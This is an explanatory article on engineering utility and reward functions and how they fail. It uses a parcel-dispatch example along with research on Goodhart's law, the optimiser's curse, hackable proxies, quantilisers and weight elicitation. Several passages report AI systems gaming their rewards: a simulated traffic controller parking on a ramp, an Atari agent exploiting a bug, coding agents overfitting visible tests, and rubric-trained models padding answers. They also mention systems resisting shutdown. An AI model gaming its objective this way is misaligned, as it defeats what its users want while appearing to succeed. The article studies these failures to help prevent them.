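# Designing a reliable utility function for real-world decision systems: how it fails and what engineers do about it

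## What a utility function does and the ways it goes wrong

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that a person or machine can choose the outcome with the highest number. Economists use utility functions to describe what people prefer, while engineers write the function first and then build a system that acts on it. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents calls this work utility engineering. One of its examples is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year of healthy life as 1 and death as 0. To judge whether a drug or operation is worth the money, many countries divide its cost by the number of quality-adjusted life years it adds.

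People can inspect explicit numbers, argue about them and test how much a decision changes when a number changes. But nobody can write down everything they want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a mug across a room. The designer wants the mug to arrive in reasonable time with nothing broken, but writes a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. Only the robot's behaviour shows whether the formula was good enough. The true utility is what the people concerned want, and the formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. A difference between the two counts as a misspecification if it changes which choice comes out best.

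### The additive form

Most practical functions build the total from parts. An attribute is one measured aspect of an outcome, such as delay or cost, and the usual way to combine n attributes is to add them up:

U = w1·u1 + ... + wn·un

In the same textbook's version, under *Preferences and Utility*, each u runs from 0 for the worst value of its attribute to 1 for the best. The weights w set how much each attribute counts relative to the others. They are never negative and sum to 1. A weight equals the change in U when its attribute goes from worst to best and the other attributes stay fixed, so it has no meaning until someone has defined "worst" and "best".

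The sum relies on the strong assumption that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the others are. This assumption fails for a traveller's plane ticket and hotel booking, since either is nearly worthless without the other. It fails in the opposite direction for two long outings on the same day, because a traveller who has been on one may not want the second.

When the outcome is uncertain, the system calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

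### One object under several names

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward at each step, and learns to seek the largest total. The reward function is a utility function that scores behaviour one step at a time. Control engineers minimise a cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward with the opposite sign. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) matches these terms to one another and adds the "fitness" of evolutionary algorithms, which is close but not identical. In each case the number ranks the possible ways of behaving, and even a perfect optimiser (the part of a system that searches for the highest score) can do no better than the ranking allows.

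Public agencies also use utility functions. Virginia ranks proposed transport projects with a score called SMART SCALE. The program's *How to Read a Scorecard* explains that staff express each measure as a percentage of the highest value among that year's projects, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results within each factor, such as safety or congestion. They then weight and add the factors, and divide the total by the project's cost. The *SMART SCALE Technical Guide* sets the weights within safety at 70% for the number of serious crashes avoided and 30% for the crash rate. Because each measure is scaled to the year's highest value, a project's score can change when another project enters or withdraws.

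Developers of language models also use a sum. They give a judging model a list of criteria, called a rubric, and train on the weighted total of the criterion scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula in this additive form.

### A dispatcher for delivery vans

Suppose a parcel company uses a program to choose each day's delivery plan. The program scores each plan on delay and fuel. Delay is the average lateness of a parcel, with u = 1 for no delay and u = 0 for 60 minutes or more. Fuel is litres per van, with u = 1 for 20 litres or less and u = 0 for 40. The owner cares somewhat more about delay than fuel, so the right weights are 0.6 for delay and 0.4 for fuel. The program has two plans to choose from.

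| Plan | Delay | Fuel | u(delay) | u(fuel) | U, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | U, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 12 min | 36 l | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Back roads | 24 min | 26 l | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The motorway might also jam one day in four, which would raise its delay to 36 minutes and lower the plan's utility to 0.32 on those days. The plan's expected utility over all days would then fall to 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.50. The rest of the example ignores these jams.

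A utility function can count the right things in the wrong proportions, an error that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call misweighting in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. If a programmer enters 0.9 for delay and 0.1 for fuel, fuel counts too little and the vans take the motorway. The choice flips only when the weight on delay passes about 0.71, so entering 0.7 would also have been wrong but would have done no harm.

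**A missing attribute.** Another plan sends the vans out at three in the morning. The roads are empty, delay falls to 6 minutes and fuel to 24 litres, and with the right weights the plan scores 0.86. It also wakes people on every street along the route. This noise is a side effect, a change that matters to people but that the function does not count. Leaving an attribute out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a system may then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the scored task. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because going around it is slower. A noise weight of about 0.18 would be enough to bring back the daytime plan, but someone has to think of including noise, and every other side effect that matters.

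The 60-minute limit on the delay scale did no harm while every plan stayed well inside it. But when it snows and every plan runs more than an hour late, delay scores 0 for all of them, whether the parcels are 70 minutes or two days late, and only fuel affects the ranking. Keeping all the vans in the garage then scores 0.40, and driving the motorway on 38 litres scores 0.04. This is **distributional shift**, a difference between the situations a function was designed for or trained on and those in which it is used. It also affects learned components. A travel-time model trained only on dry roads will keep producing forecasts in the snow, with no sign that they are worthless.

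The program has a loophole because it measures delay only up to the moment someone scans the parcel as delivered. If the staff scan every parcel at the depot, delay and fuel use are both zero, and the plan scores a perfect 1.00 even though no van leaves the depot. Getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the proxy is called reward hacking.

People found this loophole without a program's help. The United States Postal Service (USPS) measures its package service up to the first delivery attempt, which the carrier records with a "stop-the-clock" scan. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017) found 1.9 million such scans made at delivery offices instead of at the address in the second half of 2016. That was about one in a thousand of all packages scanned, but the auditors looked only at scans made between 7 p.m. and the carrier's departure the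 next morning, and another 8.3 million of those had no location data. Some causes were innocent, such as carriers scanning a stack of parcels for one customer while loading the van. In other cases, staff entered a false reason, such as a blocked mailbox, to clear the end-of-day report and avoid complaints. The problem has continued, and the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) counted about 1.1 million scans by carriers at their own office in February 2025 alone. Postal management disagreed with the finding, saying it already trains staff and monitors their scanning.

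A designer can close a loophole by changing either the reward or the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward, which should be changed, from an environment with too few constraints, which should be repaired. For the vans, the company could reward only deliveries that customers confirm, or it could buy scanners that block delivery scans inside the depot. In 2017, the postal auditors recommended a warning on the device, which is similar to the scanner fix.

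**Estimation errors** can lead to bad choices even when the utility function is exactly right. Suppose three routes truly take the same time and the program's forecasts miss by a standard deviation of 10 minutes, as often too high as too low. The program picks the route with the shortest forecast, which tends to be the one whose time it most underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example with three equal options, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Here, that means the chosen route takes an average of 8.5 minutes longer than forecast. With 30 options the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so considering more routes makes the forecast for the chosen one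 worse. The shortfall is smaller when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, but this pattern remained.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards what is normal for its kind, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. If all the forecasts are equally noisy, this corrects the predicted arrival time but doesn't change the choice of route. It can change the choice when some routes have a long record and others have hardly any.

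### Goodhart's law and the stronger optimiser

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary statistics stopped being reliable guides once central banks adopted them as targets. The popular wording, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces to Strathern in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A number can follow what people want quite closely until somebody tries to optimize it, and then become a poor guide to what they want.

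*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which can be illustrated with the vans. In the regressional kind, picking the highest score tends to pick an option whose score is too high by chance, such as the underestimated route. In the extremal kind, the search reaches conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, as happened in the snow. In the causal kind, the proxy normally accompanies the goal but does not produce it, as with early scans and satisfied customers. In the adversarial kind, someone with other aims, such as a supervisor who wants a clean report, manipulates the number directly.

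This explains how a better optimiser can produce a worse result with the same utility function. A program that can only choose between the motorway and the back roads takes the back roads, which score 0.64. If it can also change departure times, it finds the night plan, which scores 0.86. If it also controls the scanners, it scores 1.00 without delivering any parcels. The service gets worse at each step as the score rises.

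Adding a term for quiet to the sum only partly fixes it. With a weight of 0.3 on quiet and the other two weights scaled down to fit, the back-roads plan scores 0.75 and the night plan 0.60. A plan that leaves every parcel in the depot, and accurately records this, still scores 0.58, because the points for saving fuel and keeping the streets quiet make up for delivering nothing. The additive form can therefore itself be the misspecification. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on rubrics, where a model that misses the decision the user needed can make up the points with material nobody asked for. Grouping the criteria so that a group earns points only when the answer meets all of its criteria recovered a third of the lost quality.

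The harm from extra optimisation depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak version of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, where it is harmful, and prove that the distribution of extreme errors determines which version applies. A scan that wipes out a whole day's delay is more dangerous than a clock that is a few minutes out, because the highest-scoring plans will be those that use the scan. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and still found an example of over-optimisation when extreme errors were common enough.

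Pan and colleagues saw the effect in a traffic simulator, where they rewarded a controller for high average speed when the real aim was short journeys. Small models let their car merge onto the highway, but larger ones parked it permanently on the ramp, which kept the main road fast and left the passengers stuck. As models grew, true performance fell under five of the nine flawed rewards they tried, and the fall was sudden under four of those five. Larger models did not lower true performance under the other four rewards, but two of these failed in other ways in an Atari game where the agent flies a plane. Longer training lowered true performance under one, and under the other some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states conditions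 under which random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed, flawed objective is catastrophic.

Greater capability does not always make this problem worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then ran further tests that the agents never saw. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better than weaker ones on the hidden tests, but none eliminated the gap between visible and hidden scores, and longer search sometimes widened it. Capability probably helped here because the coding agents could read what their users wanted, whereas the traffic controller had only its reward. A stronger system is better both at finding loopholes and at working out what people meant, and which ability matters more depends on whether it has any information beyond the score.

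Five kinds of evidence bear on how often such failures happen and what prevents them. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but a given dispatcher may not meet them. Experiments on people who set weights can show how much the weights depend on how an analyst asks for them, but not what a machine would later do with them. Researchers who train systems on a flawed reward know the true utility because they wrote it, and they can change one thing at a time, though most of this work takes place in simulators and games. Audits of published designs show how common a flaw is in functions that engineers actually wrote, but not whether it harmed anyone. Only records of systems in use can show harm, and its cause is hard to isolate because several things usually change at once. The people affected may also disagree about what the true utility is.

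## What theory says about the cost of a wrong utility function

The loss from a wrong utility function can be very small or have no upper limit, depending on the error. In simple models, a few lines of algebra give the exact loss, and the calculation is easiest when the error is in the weights.

### Wrong weights

Suppose the parcel company has a fixed sum to divide between extra drivers, who reduce delay, and quieter vans. Each has diminishing returns, so that doubling the spending on it always adds the same amount of utility. Logarithms have this property. If f is the fraction of the budget that goes to each attribute and w is its weight, then, leaving out a constant that depends on the size of the budget,

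U = w1·log(f1) + ... + wn·log(fn)

The best way to split the money is in proportion to each attribute's weight. At that split, the last pound spent on drivers adds as much utility as the last pound spent on quieter vans, so moving money between them would not increase utility.

A program with the wrong weights will split the money in proportion to those instead. Write W for the sum of the true weights, t for each attribute's true share of that sum, and e for its estimated share. The utility lost is

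Loss = W × [t1·log(t1/e1) + ... + tn·log(tn/en)]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true shares from the estimated ones, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. It is zero only when they match. In the table below, W is 1, both true weights are 0.5, and the logarithms are natural. The last column gives the cut in the total budget that would do the same damage.

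| Estimated weights | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |

Small errors in the utility function cause little loss because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. For example, doubling the error from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the loss about four times as large. But when an error is so large that the estimated weight of something people value approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

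That last result depends on the logarithm, which makes spending nothing on an attribute infinitely bad. This may be about right for clean drinking water, but not for quieter vans. In the dispatcher's additive function, where each attribute's score runs from 0 to 1, neglecting an attribute completely can't lower utility by more than its weight. The dispatcher also chooses between separate plans instead of dividing a budget, so a wrong weight does no harm unless it changes which plan is chosen.

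The company may also change the weights later, so it matters where in the system they are applied. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares building the weights into a predictor's training, so that it learns to avoid the worse mistake, with training it only to give accurate probabilities and applying the weights afterwards. Suppose a needless detour delays the vans by 10 minutes and an unexpected jam delays them by 30. Given an accurate probability of a jam, the best rule is to take the detour whenever that probability is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If the delays change, the company only has to move the threshold. Weighted training, combined with the usual penalties on complexity, can push the predictions for risky and safe days so close together that no later threshold can separate them.

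Gans proves that applying the weights after training is at least as good as building them into training for every decision based on expected utility, provided that building them in makes extra information less valuable during training. This condition can fail under common ways of scaling the weights. Building the weights in can also be better when the people who use the predictions are bad at turning probabilities into decisions.

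### Missing attributes

A utility function gives zero weight to any attribute its designers leave out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is certain to end badly. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can describe only some of them to a robot. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. The robot receives a proxy utility that rises with every listed attribute and ignores the others, and it keeps increasing that proxy until it can't increase it any further.

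If this process converges, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose quiet is not on the list, and the streets are still fairly quiet when the robot stops. The robot could make the streets a little noisier, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a listed attribute, so it stopped before the process had converged.

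The person might still be better off if the gains in the listed attributes are large enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the trade-off with a website that recommends content. Its true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each attribute. If the site maximises only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, it reaches about 7.1 on each of the listed attributes, for a total of 14.1. A site that began with 4 on each attribute, for a total of 16, would end up worse off. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers list.

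Their main theorem gives two conditions under which true utility must eventually fall below any given level, no matter what method the robot uses or which attributes are listed. The first, which they call compactness, is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the given level. Compactness holds, for example, when utility and resource use both add up across attributes and each further unit of an attribute adds less utility per unit of resources. The second is that at least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

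Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies:

- **Hold the unlisted attributes still.** If the robot changes only listed attributes, and the proxy values those correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot then has to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has described to it. Designers approximate this with penalties on the robot's overall impact.
- **Keep changing the proxy.** The person checks the robot at regular intervals and gives it a new list, made up of the attributes where a bit more resource would currently do the most good. True utility then rises at every step until the most valuable attributes are equally worth improving. The guarantee requires a robot that never wastes resources and that changes the world slowly compared with the checks. Without the assumption about waste, the person's safest policy is to switch the robot off immediately, since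 it might destroy a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain in the proxy.

Combining the two leads to the best possible state. At each check, the person names only the attribute most worth improving and the one least worth improving, and the robot keeps all the others unchanged.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that unlisted attributes fall to their minimum but argues that compactness is the wrong test of whether this does harm. Suppose people care about happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources limit the two so that 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. Maximising the proxy produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it began with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether the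 proxy does harm. The theorem shows only that the proxy would do harm if beauty could fall low enough, and here beauty can't fall below zero.

Compactness also excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get. Neth maps the same utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two outcomes. The proxy does as much damage as before, but compactness no longer holds.

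Neth proposes two other conditions. **Minimal Balance** holds if every best possible state keeps some unlisted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result. The stronger condition, **Actual Balance**, holds if some unlisted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds for the world that began with 3 of each and fails for the one that began with 2.

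Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a designer, because it leads to a question people can answer without precise measurements. For the parcel company, the question is whether the noisiest nights imaginable would be worse than today's service, however quick and cheap the deliveries became. If they would, a program that keeps optimising without counting noise will eventually do more harm than good. The proof doesn't show how soon, because it covers only the final state.

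Neth's framework also gives the value of better measurement. In the happiness and beauty example, the best possible total is 6.64, and maximising the proxy yields 4.25. Measuring beauty and maximising the true utility is therefore worthwhile if the measurement uses up less than about 2.4 units of utility.

Neth points out that changing the list at each check requires someone to know how much every attribute matters at that moment, and people use proxies because they lack this knowledge. Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People run the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse overall, and try to build a better one. This still fails if the harm appears late, if it is masked by something else, or if the system resists being switched off.

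### When a proxy can be hacked

A utility function can leave things out without causing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of behaviors in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner likes more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is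 worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, omissions are harmless if everything omitted together matters no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

This works because the robot has only eight sets of rooms to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of behaviours there is a proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward but can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the guarantee fails if all the behaviours are mixtures of the same two.

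The guarantee no longer holds once a system can also vary its behaviour continuously, for instance by choosing at random with any probabilities. Suppose three delivery plans have true utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0.3 and 0. Both put the plans in the same order, but they disagree about whether the middle plan is better than tossing a coin between the best and worst plans. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under both, so the middle plan is better under the true utility and worse under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all random behaviours, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every behaviour exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all behaviours equally.

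A proxy can be hackable without causing problems in practice, because one reversed pair of behaviours is enough, even if the difference between them is tiny or the system would never come across either. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A hackable proxy may still pick the right option, in which case it is not misspecified in the sense that matters for a decision. However, the theorem does mean that a designer cannot prove a simplified reward safe for an unrestricted learner. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict what the system can do or how hard it optimises, and check the resulting behaviour before using it.

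Even with a perfect reward, a system that plans with a faulty model of the world, such as a wrong map of travel times, may prefer the worse of two behaviours. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are also practically unavoidable when the range of behaviours is large. For a finite list of behaviours, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee a safe model. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which no reversal exceeds a chosen size, so a system with a doubtful model can keep reversals small by planning less far ahead.

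### How much a designer would have to specify

A reversed pair may be a nuisance or a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a designer would have to supply to prevent catastrophes when the optimiser is extremely capable. They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold between two baselines. One baseline is the best a system can do without knowing anything about its surroundings or what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. The other is the result of maximising an arbitrary objective with full knowledge of the world. They expect this to be far worse, because a very capable system would rearrange the world in ways that have nothing to do with human needs.

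Their theorem puts a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

Bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between the safety threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because the designer needs more bits to point one out. The formula divides by a because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer also has to supply a long list of alternatives.

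The limit can be small. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and a is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits and the limit is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photos. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome, such as the entire future of a company's software, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives. Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among those a capable system could reach, which nobody has measured.

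The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that people on one street hate being woken at night can guess that people on the next street do too. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal value, and argue that the limit stays high if the outcomes within a group tend to be possible or impossible together. Their result also covers only objectives that judge outcomes and stay fixed once the system starts learning about its environment. They see continual feedback from people as a possible way to avoid the limit.

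### Estimation errors

The results so far concern a wrong proxy or a wrong model, but the optimiser's curse can arise from noisy estimates alone, even if they are correct on average. The program chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the estimate for the truly best option equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. The chosen option's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its own true value, and with noisy estimates it is usually higher.

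The figure of 0.85 for three equally good options is 3/(2√π), the average of the highest of three independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures show how this figure changes as the true values of the three options move apart, with the gap measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
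|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their original paper gave only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.

An option can fall short of its estimate and still be the best choice. The shortfall is largest when the gap is zero, but then no other choice would have been better. With a gap of 1, the program misses the best option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, for an average loss of at least 0.27. With a gap of 3, mistakes are so rare that the average loss is smaller than with a gap of 1. An inflated estimate does the most damage when the program compares it with an exact figure, such as the cost of keeping the present route.

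Muehlhauser (2011) describes the steps of the Bayesian correction: start with a prior, which is a distribution of the values one would expect before seeing any estimates, update it with each estimate by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by the resulting averages. If both the prior and the errors are normal, the adjusted value is

Adjusted = m + [s²/(s² + r²)] × (estimate − m)

where m is the prior's average, s its standard deviation and r the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

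Suppose routes of this kind usually take 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. The program forecasts 45 minutes for a new route, with an error of 20, and 50 minutes for a familiar one, with an error of 5. The new route looks faster, but the adjusted forecasts are 57 minutes for the new route and 52 for the familiar one, so the program should take the familiar one. If the prior is right, the disappointment disappears on average, because the adjusted forecast allows for the chance that a good forecast was due to luck.

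But the choice depends on the prior. If we assume that routes of this kind usually take 50 minutes instead of 60, the estimate is 49 minutes for the new route and 50 for the familiar one, so the new route is again the better choice. Smith and Winkler reduce the guesswork with a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. This works better with many similar options than with three.

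As with Goodhart's law, the shape of the error distribution matters. The formula above keeps equally uncertain options in their original order. But if huge errors are more common than huge true values, a very high estimate is probably a mistake, so a correction may have to reorder the options. If huge true values are more common, optimisation remains useful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

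### Optimising less hard

If strong optimisation makes these errors worse, a designer could deliberately limit it. Marklund and colleagues prove, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy optimised at some intermediate strength does better than a system with no information at all. They limit the strength with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the system close to a reference behaviour. The theorem establishes that a good setting exists but not how to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) comes closer to a method by proving that the proxy minus a suitable penalty is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

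**Satisficing** means accepting any option that meets a threshold score instead of searching for the best. On its own, this guarantees very little, because the rule doesn't favour harmless options over harmful ones that also pass. If the parcel company accepts any plan that scores at least 0.6, the back roads pass with 0.64, but so do the night plan with 0.86 and the fake depot scans with 1.00. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that the proxy remains hackable even if a system considers only behaviours that score within a small margin of the maximum.

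How the system picks from the acceptable options matters. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called the **quantiliser**. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, and which has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantiliser starts from a reference behaviour, such as the plans that human dispatchers have chosen. It ranks these plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the plans that people choose more often remaining more likely. At q = 1 it imitates the dispatchers, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to plans that people sometimes choose.

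A quantiliser discards all but the top fraction q of plans, which makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference behaviour. Because expected cost is the sum of each plan's probability times its cost, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference behaviour. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the costs are or which plans cause them.

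Suppose one past plan in a thousand involved scanning all the parcels at the depot. These plans have the highest proxy score, so a maximiser would choose one every day. A quantiliser would choose one on 1% of days with q = 0.1, and on 10% of days with q = 0.01. With q = 0.001 it would choose one every day, giving no more protection than a maximiser. A satisficer that draws plans at random from past practice and takes the first that passes its threshold gives the same protection as a quantiliser whose q is the share of past plans above that threshold, because the two choose plans with the same probabilities.

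The bound rests on several assumptions:

- **Costs are never negative.** The bound applies to harm alone and does not promise that the quantiliser will do any good.
- **The reference behaviour is safe enough.** If human dispatchers cause a fatal accident once in a million plans, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may cause one in every hundred thousand.
- **The reference suits the situation.** Plans that were safe on dry roads may be dangerous in snow, and the bound then multiplies a much higher cost.
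- **The system makes one choice.** If it quantilises ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference. To keep the original bound, the designer has to apply the rule once to the whole sequence.

Because a quantiliser stays close to past practice, it also misses most of the benefit of an excellent new plan. It can never choose a plan that has no chance of appearing in the reference behaviour, and it will rarely choose one that people hardly ever use. The same restriction prevents most of the harm from a new loophole.

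## Experiments on how people set weights

The delivery example gave the right weights, 0.6 for delay and 0.4 for fuel. A real owner has to find them by answering an analyst's questions, a process called elicitation. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether the answers reflect what people want or depend on how the analyst asks. Most of their subjects were students facing invented decisions, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of an error than of its size in a real project.

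### Neglecting the range

An attribute's weight reflects the value of going from its worst level to its best, so the weight has to grow when that range grows. Suppose a buyer gives cost and delay a weight of 0.5 each when the offers differ by up to $1,000 and 10 days. Ten days are then worth $1,000, so a day is worth $100. A new offer then widens the cost range to $20,000. If the buyer keeps the same weights, ten days are worth $20,000 and a day is worth $2,000, although the buyer's preferences haven't changed. To keep a day at $100, the weight on cost has to rise to about 0.95 and the weight on delay fall to about 0.05.

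People make only part of this adjustment. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and tested two ways of getting weights. One was a direct method based on ratios of importance, and the other was a regression procedure. The adjustment was too small with both, though regression did better. Their range sensitivity index expresses the shortfall in terms of a weight's odds, w/(1 − w):

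Index = (new odds − old odds) / (required odds − old odds)

An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting (explained below), and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs.

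The table applies these figures to the buyer, whose odds on cost should rise from 1 to 20. The experiments used other attributes and ranges, so the dollar amounts only illustrate what the index means.

| Method | Index | Value of a day |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | $2,000 |
| Direct importance | 0.12 | $610 |
| Average for von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | $270 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | $160 |
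| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | $130 to $150 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | $100 |

Even an index of 0.62 can lead to the wrong choice. In one of Monat's examples, three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and the buyer initially gives price a weight of 0.7. Adjusting fully for the small price range would cut that weight to 0.18, and the best car would score highest. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car scores highest by a narrow margin, although it is no better than the others on anything except price.

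One explanation is that people already have a range in mind from experience. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, and in five of them subjects did not change their weights when the range changed. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which the subjects could not relate to anything they knew. However, students in a study by Goldstein did change their weights when the range of apartment rents changed.

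An organisation can also build this error into its rules. Virginia's SMART SCALE keeps its weights fixed while its ranges change from year to year, so an avoided crash can earn more points in one year than in the next.

### Splitting an attribute

The list of attributes also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

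Suppose an analyst splits the vans' delay into morning, afternoon and evening delay, and the owner gives these three and fuel equal weight. Delay then has a total weight of 0.75, which is above the 0.71 at which the choice flips, so the vans take the motorway.

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied the effect in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tried to remove it through instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. The residents' result matters more in practice because the decision would affect them. It also means that in any such decision, whether about a lake or the allocation of donor lungs, whoever draws up the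 list of attributes can influence the outcome.

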